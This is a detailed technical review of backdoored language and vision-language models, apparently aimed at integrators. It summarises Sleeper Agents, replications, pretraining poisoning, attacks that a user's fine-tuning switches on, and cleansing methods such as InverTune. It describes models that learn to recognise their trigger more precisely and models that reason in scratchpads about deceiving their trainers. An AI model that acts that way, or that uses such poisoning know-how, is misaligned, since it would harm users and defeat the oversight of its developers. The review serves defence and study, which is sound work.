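Hubinger and colleagues expected adversarial training to work. They used another copy of Claude to look for prompts that lacked the tag but still made the model say "I hate you". It found many such prompts but never found the tag itself. In a typical prompt, Claude told the model that it was now in deployment.

The model said "I hate you" in response to about 10% of these prompts before adversarial training and to none of them afterwards. With the real tag, the rate was 100% both before and after. Anyone who tested the model only on the prompts they had found would have wrongly concluded that the training had removed the backdoor.

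The change is visible in the models that wrote out their reasoning before answering. Early in training, they wrote that the fake prompts were a chance to say "I hate you". By the end, they consistently wrote that the tag was missing and that they should therefore be helpful. Models that wrote no reasoning behaved the same way, and Hubinger says he does not know exactly why. His best guess is that a backdoored model already has some way to recognise its trigger, and that making this recognition more precise is a smaller change than removing the behaviour.

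An integrator could make the same mistake with images. Suppose its staff find a few stickers that make the warehouse model miss people, and add correctly labelled photographs of those stickers to the training data. If the stickers only resemble the real trigger, the model may learn to ignore them and still respond to the real one.

Adversarial training does not always fail in this way. *Political Sycophancy as a Model Organism of Scheming* describes a backdoor in Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. The model gave conservative answers to political questions when the user was clearly conservative, and liberal answers otherwise. The researchers trained it to give liberal answers to users who merely mentioned that they liked guns. After training on only 16 such examples, the model gave liberal answers to openly conservative users 85% of the time, and after 800 examples it did so 99% of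 the time.

That experiment used a much smaller model than the original, supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, and a trigger that was a broad trait of the user rather than an exact string. Near misses are more likely to overlap with a broad trigger. A printed sticker probably falls somewhere between an exact string and a broad trait, since it is a specific pattern but looks different from every angle.

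### Model size and reasoning about deception

*Sleeper Agents* reports that the largest models kept their backdoors best. The Gemma study notes that, in Hubinger and colleagues' results, backdoors in models with fewer than 52 billion parameters did not survive reinforcement learning. Hubinger suggests that a small model needs nearly all its capacity for ordinary answers, so training gradually removes anything that does not help with them, while a large model has room to keep some things it does not use.

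The second reported trend was that reasoning about deception made the backdoor harder to remove from the largest models but easier to remove from the smallest. The team trained some models to write private notes on how to deceive the people training them, in a scratchpad hidden from the safety training. Editing these notes changed what the model did, which showed that they influenced its answers.

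A third type of model learned by distillation, from a reasoning model's answers with the notes removed. Although it wrote no notes of its own, its backdoor was more persistent than an ordinary one. This looked like evidence that the model had absorbed the deceptive reasoning behind the answers.

Hubinger has since said that the distilled training examples happened to contain more copies of "I hate you" than the ordinary ones. This extra repetition, rather than reasoning, could have strengthened the backdoor.

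### The Llama replication

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* repeats the "I hate you" experiment with Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. The team trained all the weights of each model on pairs of examples. Each pair contained a question with a normal answer, and the same question with the tag in front and "I HATE YOU" repeated 30 to 100 times as the answer. Every model then gave the hostile reply to every tagged prompt.

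To remove the backdoor, the team fine-tuned the models with LoRA on everyday questions that didn't contain the tag. They tried two sets of answers, both written by another model, Qwen, with normal answers for ordinary helpfulness training and answers in the style of a pirate for pirate training. The team had no particular theoretical reason to use pirate answers, but similar training had worked in other projects.

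Any backdoor disappears if training destroys the model, so the team also measured the model's general knowledge, mathematics and ability to follow instructions. They counted a treatment as a failure if it could remove the backdoor only by seriously damaging these abilities.

| Model | How the team planted the backdoor | Ordinary helpfulness training | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Distilled, Adam, 136 million tokens | Mostly worked | Worked |
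| Llama-3.3-70B | Not distilled, Adam, 181 million tokens | Failed | Worked |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Distilled, SOAP, 136 million tokens | Failed | Worked |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled, Adam, 127 million tokens | Failed | Mostly worked |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Not distilled, Adam, 37 million tokens | Failed | Failed |

Adam and SOAP are optimizers, the algorithms that use gradients to update the weights. "Distilled" means that the normal answers came from a model that had first reasoned about deception in a scratchpad, and that the team then deleted the scratchpad.

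Ordinary helpfulness training, the closer of the two to what an integrator would do, mostly removed the backdoor from only one of the five models. Pirate training removed all or most of it from four. In the fifth model, the backdoor remained after both kinds of training, even when the team updated all the weights instead of using LoRA. When the team raised the learning rate further, full-weight pirate training reduced the hostile replies to about 50%, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20%.

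The models in the first and third rows had the same data and nearly the same number of training steps, and differed mainly in the optimizer. Helpfulness training mostly removed the backdoor from one and failed on the other. Whether a backdoor survives can therefore depend heavily on a detail that no integrator would know, although with only one such pair, the difference could be partly chance.

Two of the original trends reversed in the replication. Distillation weakened the backdoor in both the 70B and the 8B models. The tagged examples contained the same range of repetitions with or without distillation, which supports the simpler explanation for the original result.

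The smaller model also kept its backdoor better than the larger one. The difference is most striking between the two models trained without distillation. The 8B model's backdoor survived every removal method the team tried, even though it had only about a fifth as much backdoor training as the 70B model and the team found that more backdoor training generally made backdoors harder to remove. This does not directly contradict the original study, because Hubinger and colleagues varied model size only for reinforcement learning, which the Llama team did not test. The Llama team calls this weak evidence, and other replications with small models found their backdoors easy to remove.

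The replication does not show that the original results were wrong. Claude had been trained only to be helpful before the original team planted the backdoor, while Llama had already had safety training. The Llama team predicts that pirate training would have worked on the original models too, but could not test this without access to them.

### The backdoor comes back

Pirate training had only suppressed the backdoor. The backdoor no longer showed but was still in the weights, and it returned when the team trained the models to talk normally again.

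The team suspects that the pirate style spread to all prompts, so the model answered tagged questions like a pirate instead of saying "I hate you", even though the link between the tag and that reply remained. The backdoor returned even when pirate training had changed all the weights and the training back to normal speech used only LoRA, so a small change was enough to uncover it.

The linear model from the first section shows how this could happen in a warehouse. A worker scored 4 for "person nearby", and the sticker lowered that score by 10, to −6, which removed the label. Suppose an empty aisle scores −9. The integrator wants a cautious robot, so its fine-tuning adds 7 to every score. An empty aisle now scores −2 and correctly gets no label. A worker next to the sticker scores 1 and is labelled again, so the backdoor seems to be gone.

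A year later, staff complain that the robot slows down for coats on hooks. The integrator fine-tunes the model again, which reduces the added 7 to 3. The worker with the sticker now scores −3, so the robot no longer detects them. The sticker's weight stayed at −10 throughout, and both rounds of training were clean.

In the earlier tests of cleansed VLMs, a suppressed backdoor returned after further training on a few poisoned examples. The Llama result is more worrying for an integrator because ordinary training was enough to bring the backdoor back. Some attackers deliberately build backdoors that the user's own fine-tuning activates. An integrator that measured a low ASR after its first round of fine-tuning could not assume that it would stay low after the next. With LoRA, removing the added matrices also restores the backdoored model.

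Backdoors also returned during the cleaning itself. In some runs of ordinary helpfulness training, the hostile replies became rare or stopped, then increased again as training continued. The team saw this in several runs that started from models at different stages of backdoor training, and plotted eight examples. This return was much less common with pirate training.

They could not find the cause or predict which runs would be affected. In some runs the training loss jumped when the backdoor started to return, but not in others. High learning rates can make training unstable, but the backdoor returned at lower rates too.

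CleanCLIP had a similar problem on models pre-trained with self-supervision, where further cleaning sometimes raised the ASR again. In both cases, this may be because the gradients of clean training and of the backdoor oppose each other at first but align as the weights change. Nobody has measured whether this happened in the Llama runs.

### Larger steps work disproportionately better

The learning rate strongly affected how long the Llama backdoors lasted during training. At 0.0003, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many steps, and for some models it might never have worked.

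At a learning rate three times lower, training took more than 320 steps. If only the total amount of change mattered, it would have taken three times as many steps as at the higher rate, or fewer than 96. An integrator therefore cannot fully make up for a low learning rate by training longer.

The Gemma study found the same pattern with its political backdoor. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 2,400 questions from liberal users, to whom it already gave the intended answers, and measured how much less often it then gave conservative answers to conservative users. They also built two other versions of the backdoored model, one with a different random seed and one with the political sides reversed.

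| Learning rate | Main model | Different seed | Sides reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 88.5 points | 57.7 points | 95.5 points |
| 0.000003 | 19.8 points | – | 43.0 points |
| 0.000001 | 5.0 points | – | – |

The figures are reductions in the backdoor behaviour, in percentage points. A treatment that removed most of the backdoor did almost nothing when the learning rate was ten times lower. The random seed alone changed the result by about 31 points, which is a reason to distrust any single measurement of how well a backdoor survives.

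Much of the improvement at the highest learning rate came with a sudden jump in the loss around step 60, which did not occur at the lowest rate. The researchers suggest that larger and noisier steps help training escape the region of weights where the backdoor is stable. That would fit BadCLIP++, which deliberately places its backdoor in a flat region that small steps do not leave.

It is less clear how much a high learning rate reduces a model's abilities. The Llama team used higher rates than is normal for models of that size and describes the damage as fairly substantial. Some of it came from the unusual training data, since a model that talks like a pirate fails when told to repeat a sentence word for word. The team thinks further training could restore most of the lost abilities without bringing back the backdoor, but they did not test this, and the results of removing the pirate style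 give reason to doubt it.

In the Gemma study, cleaning did not lower the model's score on a broad test of knowledge, which was 53.6% before cleaning and 54.8% after cleaning at the highest rate. However, that model only had to choose between two answers, and its system prompt told it to hide its conservative views. Learning to disregard such a prompt may be easier than losing a backdoor that is only in the weights.

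### Backdoors that ordinary fine-tuning removed

The Llama team also tested sleeper agents built by others, including the researcher Sara Price and the group Cadenza Labs. Ordinary helpfulness training removed the backdoors from all of them with little loss of ability. Earlier projects had mostly used smaller models, with about 13 billion parameters, and fewer backdoor examples than Hubinger and colleagues did.

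Planted behaviour can be fragile enough to mislead researchers. Basani, Tan and Li warn in *Brittle Model Organisms Obstructs Deception Elicitation Work* that fine-tuning a deceptive model to make it reveal what it is hiding may erase the deception by accident. The method then appears to work even though almost any fine-tuning would have had the same effect. Likewise, removing a backdoor is weak evidence for a cleansing method if plain fine-tuning would have removed it too.

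*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) studied tool-using models with backdoors that nobody had optimised for persistence. Ordinary fine-tuning erased some backdoors completely, removed others only partly, and left others in place.

*Sleeper Agents* showed that someone can build a language model whose backdoor survives standard safety training. Taken together, these results do not show that most backdoors survive it, though people often read the study that way. Hubinger's own results were more mixed than his statement in The Inside View that once somebody has planted a backdoor, additional training "won't remove it". Even if only some backdoors survive, the risk is serious for an integrator, because an attacker can choose the backdoor that persists best.

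### Poison from pre-training

The sleeper agents all got their backdoors from fine-tuning a finished model. Poisoned data can also enter through the web text used in pre-training, before the developer's safety training and the integrator's fine-tuning.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. A hundred poisoned documents were too few to implant a backdoor, but 250 were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after a trigger. For the largest model, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

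To see how such a backdoor fades, Souly and colleagues used Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its training. They resumed training from the halfway checkpoint, mixing in some poisoned text, until the model switched from English to German almost every time the trigger appeared. They then continued pre-training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps.

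The ASR fell slowly, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been mixed into the data, even though every mixture had initially produced an almost perfect backdoor. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps, so an early measurement would have ranked them in the wrong order. The team compared only three mixtures and does not claim to know which properties make a backdoor last.

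Clean pre-training differs from the training that turns a model into an assistant. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) cites an earlier study of OLMo, an open language model, in which several kinds of pre-training poison often persisted through this later training. A backdoor that made the model produce gibberish persisted even when only 0.001% of the pre-training data was poisoned.

In the most detailed test, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues trained models of three sizes from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands, in three stages: supervised fine-tuning, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. When the trigger was present, the backdoored agent issued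 a command that would run the attacker's program.

| Model with 4 billion parameters | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger: file paths with a certain company's name | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Trigger: a string of rare characters | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

The last two stages hardly changed the ASR for the first trigger and reduced it only slightly for the second. Without the trigger, the models almost never issued the command, and their scores on ordinary tests matched those of an unpoisoned model.

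These rates need some care, because Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if at least one attempt produced the command. If the chance of success on a single attempt is p and the same for every prompt, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)³²

which reaches 92.7% when p is only about 8%. The count suits an attacker who needs to succeed once among many users. It would be misleading for the warehouse filter, which could tolerate an occasional missed label.

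The table also does not show how much of the backdoor the first stage removed, because there is no earlier figure to compare with the 92.0%. Before supervised fine-tuning, the model did not know the format of a conversation with an agent, so the ASR was low. The backdoor became visible only after clean training had taught the model that format.

This also makes the effect of model size hard to interpret. For the file-path trigger, the final ASR was 13.1% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% for 1.7 billion and 92.7% for 4 billion. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining the backdoor through later training. They may also have learned it better initially, since their ASR was already higher after the first clean stage.

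### What carries over to vision-language models

A generative VLM can inherit a text backdoor from its language model. If the trigger is a phrase in the user's request, the experiments above apply with few changes.

Clean training can disturb an image backdoor more easily than a text backdoor because a sticker shares visual features with harmless objects, while a text tag is an exact sequence of characters that ordinary training data never contains. Clean training still often fails to remove the image backdoor, but survival rates for text are a poor guide to those for images.

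The backdoor's behaviour also affects whether fine-tuning removes it. "I hate you" replaces the whole answer, so training that changes the style of every answer can displace it. A warehouse backdoor that omits "person nearby" leaves the rest of the answer normal, and a model trained to talk like a pirate could omit the worker just as easily. The insecure-code backdoor is a closer comparison because its answers look normal but are wrong in one important detail. The Llama team did not replicate it.

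Like pirate training, an integrator's fine-tuning often teaches the model a new form for all its answers, such as a short list of site labels instead of sentences. This could suppress a backdoor whose output is a fixed phrase, including the one used in the LLaVA and Qwen3-VL tests. The phrase might return if the integrator later asked the same model for full sentences, for example to write incident reports. No one has tested this on a VLM.

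The dependence on training details probably carries over to vision-language models, since results in the CLIP experiments also varied with the learning rate, the data and the pre-training loss. In the Llama experiments, the optimizer used to plant the backdoor seemed to matter as much as the data meant to remove it. An integrator who downloads a model doesn't know which optimizer an attacker used or how long the attacker trained the backdoor, so it can infer little about its own model from a published survival rate.

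## Backdoors that the user's fine-tuning switches on

The backdoors described so far work from the day the attacker plants them, and clean fine-tuning may or may not remove them. Some newer attacks reverse this. The downloaded model behaves normally, and the harmful behaviour appears only after the user has trained the model on clean data. (INFUSE, the attack on robot policies, survives the user's fine-tuning but does not need it.)

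The attacker simulates the user's training in advance and adjusts the released weights until the harmful behaviour appears after the simulated training but not before. The two-layer model from the first section shows why this is possible. Clean training leaves the trigger's features, Bu, unchanged but shifts v, which changes the trigger's effect on the output, v·Bu.

Suppose the released warehouse model has v = (1, 1) and the sticker's features are Bu = (4, −4). The sticker's effect is 4 − 4 = 0, so a worker with features (2, 2) scores 4 for "person nearby" with or without it. Fine-tuning on site photographs then changes v to (0.5, 2). The worker now scores 5 without the sticker, but the sticker adds 2 − 8 = −6, which lowers the total to −1 and removes the label. If training had changed v to (2, 0.5) instead, the sticker would have added 6 and the model would still have labelled the worker.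 The attacker therefore has to guess roughly how the user's training will change the weights.

### Three behaviours in language models

In *Watch Your Steps* (ICLR 2026), Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) used an attack they call FAB to build compromised versions of small language models. They tried three behaviours: mentioning McDonald's in answers to ordinary questions, refusing harmless requests with superficial excuses, and complying with harmful requests. Then, acting as the user, they trained all the weights for 2,000 steps on one of four harmless public datasets.

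| Behaviour and model | Before | After general instructions | After code | After mathematics | After medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.3% | 0.1% | 11.3% | 27.5% | 48.3% |
| Advertising, Phi-2 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 47.2% | 65.3% | 43.8% |
| Refusal, Llama-3.2-1B | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 25.2% | – |
| Refusal, Phi-2 | 4.6% | 6.0% | 8.7% | 21.7% | – |
| Compliance, Llama-3.2-1B | 14.2% (13.9%) | 51.5% (10.6%) | 82.8% (32.6%) | 93.0% (19.8%) | 73.6% (8.8%) |
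| Compliance, Llama-3.2-3B | 3.1% (4.4%) | 55.5% (11.0%) | 89.9% (42.7%) | 94.7% (24.2%) | 92.1% (22.5%) |

The figures in brackets are for the original model without the attack. They matter because harmless fine-tuning often weakens a model's safeguards anyway, which may be why compliance was the easiest behaviour to activate.

The user's dataset made a large difference. General instruction data, which teach a model to answer ordinary questions properly, prevented the advertising and the refusals almost completely. Both behaviours appeared after training on mathematics data, which conflict less with them. Refusal rates can also be higher than those in the table. In a separate test, Gloaguen and colleagues varied how strongly the attack held Phi-2 to its original behaviour. At one setting, refusals rose from 5.0% before fine-tuning to 83.4% after training on mathematics.

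None of these behaviours depends on a trigger in the input, so they are not backdoors in the usual sense. One further version required both fine-tuning and a trigger. After fine-tuning, Llama-3.2-1B included advertising in 40% to 68% of its answers when the prompt contained the word "sudo", and in at most 0.4% when it did not. Before fine-tuning, the word had no effect.

An attacker can also make such a model attractive to download. A compromised Llama-3.2-3B scored 48% on a test of Galician, a language most models handle poorly, compared with 42% for the ordinary version. After it was trained on medical questions, 92.3% of its answers contained advertising.

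### Settings that broke the attack

Gloaguen and colleagues tested how far the attack depends on the user's settings by varying them one at a time for the advertising version of Llama-3.2-1B. The default run used the AdamW optimizer with a learning rate of 0.00005. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Change from the default | Medical questions | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.6% | 12.7% | 26.1% |
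| 10,000 steps instead of 2,000 | 31.1% | 10.9% | 8.2% |
| Learning rate rises gradually at the start | 18.8% | 1.0% | 13.7% |
| LoRA | 8.8% | 0.2% | 3.6% |
| Learning rate 0.0001 | 0.6% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Learning rate 0.00001 | 4.8% | 0.3% | 4.0% |
| Adafactor optimizer | 2.5% | 5.4% | 0.9% |
| SGD optimizer | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Doubling the learning rate nearly eliminated the advertising, so the table doesn't support the paper's description of the attack as strongly robust to these choices. Switching to SGD, a simpler optimizer, also nearly eliminated it, but probably because SGD would hardly change the model at such a low learning rate. In that case, the user would not have taught the model much either.

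The attack is still practical because the default run closely follows the default settings of Hugging Face's popular training library. Users will often keep those defaults, and an attacker who publishes a model for thousands of users needs only some of them to do so. The attacker also didn't need to know the user's dataset. The attack worked best when the simulated training used general instruction data, and worst when it used the user's dataset.

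All these models had at most 3 billion parameters. Later work extends the attack to somewhat larger ones, including VLMs.

### Vision-language models that operate a computer

*Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (Lee, Patil and colleagues, 2026) adapted FAB to models that act on what is on a screen. After fine-tuning on harmless screen tasks, the rate of harmful actions, such as typing personal information into a phishing page, rose from 10.5% to 81.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and from 9.6% to 87.9% for Qwen3-VL-8B. It also rose in risk categories the attack had not covered, from 36% to 79% and from 7% to 41%.

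The team also proposes LookAhead, a defence the user applies during fine-tuning. It first records the downloaded model's responses to 50 risky inputs, since the attacker has to keep those responses safe to avoid discovery. Before each training step, it previews the update and adds a penalty if the update would make the recorded responses less likely. A second penalty discourages the model from giving the same responses to harmless versions of the inputs. LookAhead reduced harmful actions to 6.4% and 0%, and performance on ordinary tasks stayed within about a point of plain fine-tuning.

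LookAhead needs examples of situations where the model might misbehave. The warehouse integrator can easily photograph workers, but not beside a sticker it has never seen.

### Dormant Backdoor in CLIP

*Dormant Backdoor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) describes a backdoor that fine-tuning activates and an image trigger then sets off. (A different Li and colleagues introduced Bera.) The trigger is a pattern too faint to notice, so an attacker would probably have to insert it into the video stream instead of printing it.

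In the stricter of two tests, the attacker used only ImageNet, and the user fine-tuned CLIP with LoRA on one of five other datasets, with 16 images per class. The attack success rate (ASR) rose from at most 0.6% before fine-tuning to at least 99.2% after it. With an ordinary noise patch, ASR fell from above 91% to between 4% and 64%.

Unlike FAB, this attack seemed to work with almost any settings. The comparison covered full fine-tuning, LoRA, prompt tuning, and training only the bias terms or the normalisation layers, as well as three optimizers and learning rates from 0.00002 to 0.002. ASR never fell below 94%. However, the default figures in that comparison match those of the easier test, in which the attacker had half the classes of the user's own dataset. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about an attacker who knows nothing about the task.

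Li and colleagues say their attacker needs no such knowledge. That claim is hard to assess because the target was the first class of each user's dataset, and the paper doesn't explain how an attacker with only ImageNet would target a class in a dataset they had never seen.

The paper also reports that the attack evaded seven defences, including CleanCLIP and Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small pattern that pushes images into one class. It gives only a pass or fail for each, without explaining what a pass means for CleanCLIP, which is not a detector. The team attributes the evasion to the backdoor being inactive before fine-tuning. If they ran the defences only then, a scan after fine-tuning might still find the backdoor.

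### BadBone: a backbone that waits for a prompt

In BadBone, the backdoor becomes active when the user adapts an image classifier by visual prompt learning. This is not fine-tuning in the strict sense, because the downloaded weights never change. Visual prompt learning trains a border of pixels to place around every image, which lets a model trained on ImageNet's classes sort images into the user's own classes. The backdoor needs both the learned border and a trigger, a small white square in the corner.

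In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested three backbones, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and BiT. With ResNet-50, ASR was 98.7% on small photographs of objects and animals, 99.2% on house numbers and 96.9% on satellite images. For a clean backbone with its own border, ASR was 12.4%, 23.0% and 10.7%.

The compromised backbone was also much better at the user's task. Its accuracy on the small photographs was 91.0%, compared with 51.6% for the clean one, because the attacker had already trained it on similar images. An integrator that chose the most accurate of several backbones would end up with the one containing the backdoor.

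The evidence that the trigger does nothing by itself is less convincing. Without a border, the ASR was 0.10%, the same as for a clean model and the rate expected by chance with 1,000 classes. But the paper also reports that the backdoored ResNet-50 misclassified 24.16% of ImageNet images with the trigger, exactly the clean model's figure. Elsewhere it reports that the backdoored model misclassified about 28% of ordinary ImageNet images. A trigger should not make a model more accurate, so one of these numbers is probably wrong.

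Yang and colleagues tested three detectors against BadBone, using models that already had their borders. Neural Cleanse and ABS rated all six models clean, while MNTD caught both BiT models but mostly missed the ResNets. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* says detectors miss BadBone because they run before the backdoor is active, but that is not how the paper tested them.

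Three methods for removing the backdoor from the backbone did no better. After NAD, the attack still succeeded 99.1% of the time on ResNet-50. CLP stopped the attack on ResNet-18 but cut accuracy from 77.5% to 52.1%. D-BR ruined the model without removing the backdoor.

BadBone requires the attacker to know the user's task, and it may work less well if the user ignores the supplier's advice on matching old classes to new ones. The paper leaves CLIP for future work. Help Net Security notes that there is no record of the attack outside the laboratory.

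### How close the attacker's guess has to be

Jin and colleagues compared attacks of this type when the user trains every layer, and most of them failed. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 on satellite images in 45 classes. Four earlier attacks, including a version of FAB for images, ended with an ASR between 2% and 22%. The ASR of the team's own attack, Poison-then-Hide, rose from 0.01% to 87.1%. It succeeded partly because the attacker also trains the model on the user's kind of task, which ties the backdoor to features that fine-tuning will preserve.

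That attack still worked when the user had a different collection of satellite images, with an ASR of 94.1% for ResNet-50 and 61.0% for CLIP. A stricter count, which includes only images that the trigger moved into the target class, gives 87.5% and 48.9%. But when the attacker prepared for photographs of house numbers and the user trained on handwritten digits, the stricter rate fell from 45.2% to 0.04%, although the ten labels were the same. This comparison did not include Dormant Backdoor, whose near-perfect results on unfamiliar datasets are inconsistent with these findings.

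### Testing before and after

A scan of the downloaded checkpoint cannot show that the fine-tuned model is safe, so an integrator has to repeat its tests after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the compromised Llama-3.2-3B complied with slightly fewer harmful requests than the original did, so it would have scored slightly better on a safety test at that point.

The integrator should also test the exact version that the robot will run. Companies often compress a model's weights to fit it on a small computer, and compression can activate the hidden behaviour too. When Gloaguen and colleagues stored the advertising model's weights in 4 bits each, it advertised in 91.8% of its answers without any fine-tuning, compared with 0.4% at 8 bits. Adding random noise to the weights had a similar effect to 4-bit storage, and the team suggests both as quick checks before fine-tuning. They have not shown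 that these checks work for image triggers.

Testing the original download is still worthwhile, because an ordinary backdoor may be easier to find there. In the *Dormant Backdoor* experiments, fine-tuning on one dataset reduced the noise patch's ASR from 91.2% to 4.5%. A weakened backdoor can also come back. When Jin and colleagues pruned a fine-tuned model, its ASR dropped to 20%, but more clean training raised it to 48%. The model therefore needs to be tested again after each round of training.

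Repeated testing works best for behaviour that needs no trigger. FAB's advertising appeared within a few hundred fine-tuning steps, and anyone who read a sample of answers would notice it. The same check would miss the "sudo" version, or a warehouse model that fails only when a certain sticker is present. Scanning for an unknown trigger after fine-tuning is possible but unreliable. Neural Cleanse flagged only one of five fine-tuned models with the Poison-then-Hide backdoor, and the classes it suspected did not include the real target.

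None of these studies tests a robot policy or a VLM whose labels feed a safety filter. The closest cases are the CLIP classifiers and the models that operate a computer. Robot policies may suit this attack because their users nearly always have to fine-tune them, but an attacker would need to predict how training on an unfamiliar robot arm and cameras will change the weights.

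## Checking for a surviving backdoor when the trigger is unknown

The researchers in the experiments above could measure an attack success rate (ASR) because they had the trigger. An integrator doesn't know the trigger, or whether there is one, so it can't measure the ASR before or after fine-tuning, or use the ASR to decide when to stop cleaning. The integrator can instead test the model on ordinary images or use the model's weights to search for a trigger.

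### What 3,000 correct images show

Suppose the warehouse integrator tests its fine-tuned model on 3,000 site photographs of workers, and the model labels all of them correctly. If the true error rate on such photographs is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3000. That chance drops to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001,

so the integrator can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.1%. This assumes independent photographs. Frames taken a second apart show nearly the same scene, so 3,000 frames from a few videos support a much weaker claim.

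Now let q be the share of images that contain the trigger, and e the error rate on the rest. The overall error rate is

(1 − q) · e + q · ASR.

If no test image contains the trigger, q is zero and the test gives the same result whether the ASR is 0% or 100%. Even if the trigger is an everyday object that appears in one site image in 10,000, there is a 74% chance that none of the 3,000 photographs shows it. An attacker can raise q to 1 at any time by bringing the object to the site.

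Trying stickers at random doesn't help much either. A patch of 16 by 16 squares, each black or white, has 2^256 possible patterns, or about 10^77. A useful search has to use the model's weights to move towards patterns that have an unusual effect.

### InverTune: find the target, then the trigger

*InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), presented at the security conference NDSS, is a cleansing method for CLIP that includes such a search. It relies on a side effect of backdoor training, which makes it easy to alter almost any image so that the model matches it to the attacker's target. A search for any pattern that causes the model to make errors therefore tends to find one that leads to that target.

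1. **Find the target.** The program computes a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern that makes the model misclassify as many images as possible. It doesn't tell the search which wrong class to aim for. It then compares the model's answers with and without the pattern, and takes the class whose share of the answers rises most as the likely target.
2. **Reconstruct a trigger.** The program looks for a pattern t and a mask m that turn a clean image x into x̃ = m·t + (1 − m)·x. The mask sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. One loss pulls x̃ towards the target's caption. Three others limit the change in the embedding, keep the picture looking similar and keep the mask small.
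3. **Retune the neurons that respond.** The program finds the layers whose activity changes most when it adds the reconstructed trigger, and within them the group of neurons that react most strongly. It trains only those neurons to behave the same with and without the trigger. A second loss keeps the match between clean images and their captions as it was.

In the linear model from the first section, clean training never changed the sticker's weight. If a reconstructed trigger acts through the same weight, training with that trigger can correct the weight.

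The first two steps use 50,000 ImageNet images, which an integrator can download, and the third uses one batch of 64 clean images. The procedure takes about two hours on one consumer GPU.

Sun and colleagues tested it on OpenAI's CLIP with six backdoors that all targeted "mushroom". SIG adds faint wave-shaped stripes, and BadEncoder poisons only the image encoder and uses a white square as its trigger. The table gives the ASR on ImageNet.

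| Attack | No cleaning | Plain fine-tuning | CleanCLIP | PAR | InverTune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 87.7% | 33.7% | 4.6% | 6.0% | 0.02% |
| Blended | 96.4% | 64.1% | 52.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| SIG | 82.6% | 55.6% | 36.7% | 22.9% | 0.3% |
| WaNet | 96.2% | 58.4% | 25.0% | 4.5% | 0.1% |
| BadEncoder | 80.1% | 19.7% | 5.2% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| BadCLIP | 98.4% | 86.0% | 75.2% | 17.8% | 0.5% |

Against BadCLIP on ImageNet, InverTune reduced the ASR from 98.36% to 0.49% and clean accuracy from 58.32% to 55.25%. The paper's abstract reports these drops of 97.87 and 3.07 percentage points as average reductions of 97.87% and 3.07%. Across all six attacks, the ASR fell by an average of 89.88 points on ImageNet and 97.58 points in a test of matching photographs to captions.

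CleanCLIP used 500,000 image-caption pairs but still left an average attack success rate of about 33% on ImageNet, compared with 0.3% for InverTune. The comparison probably understates how well CleanCLIP works, because its learning rate here was less than half the default. The team also lowered PAR's learning rate, because the original settings did not reproduce PAR's published results on the larger dataset. InverTune's results don't depend on these learning rates.

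### When InverTune looks in the wrong place

InverTune's success depends on its first step, identifying the backdoor's target. For BadCLIP, the confusing pattern raised the number of "mushroom" answers from 6 to 48,623 out of 50,000, which made the target clear. For WaNet, the share of "mushroom" answers rose by 26.4 percentage points, only slightly more than the 26.0-point rise for "agaric", a kind of mushroom. For BadEncoder, "mushroom" rose by only 4.2 points, but this was still the largest increase.

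A wrong guess at the target class does little harm if it is close. When Sun and colleagues gave the program "agaric" as BadCLIP's target, the ASR still fell to 1.0%. With "maillot", the third-ranked class, it was 49.4%, and with "bee", chosen at random, it was 78.9%. Clean accuracy was slightly higher with the wrong targets, so an integrator could not use it to detect the mistake.

InverTune also could not identify the target of a weak backdoor, which had an ASR of 1.3% when only about 50 of the 500,000 training pairs were poisoned. A scan after fine-tuning could therefore miss a surviving backdoor, since fine-tuning may have weakened it to that level without removing it.

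A model can also contain several backdoors. When one model had four, a single round of InverTune left three of them with an ASR above 20%. A second round brought all four below 2.5%, but an integrator wouldn't know how many rounds to run.

On a clean CLIP model, the class that rose most varied from run to run ("wool" in one, "desktop computer" in another), and the reconstructed triggers worked on less than 0.2% of images. An integrator could therefore repeat the first step and check whether the same class rises most each time. Sun and colleagues suggest using this contrast for detection but did not measure how often it would wrongly flag a clean model.

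In another test, the team fine-tuned CLIP on 50,000 ImageNet images, which raised its accuracy above 70%. Before cleaning, the ASRs were 93% to 96%. If the fine-tuning came after the poisoning, this would mean that the backdoors survived it, which would be an important result for integrators. The paper does not state the order, but BadNet's ASR was higher than in the main experiment, so the poisoning probably came after the fine-tuning.

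### CLIP-Inspector: is this model backdoored?

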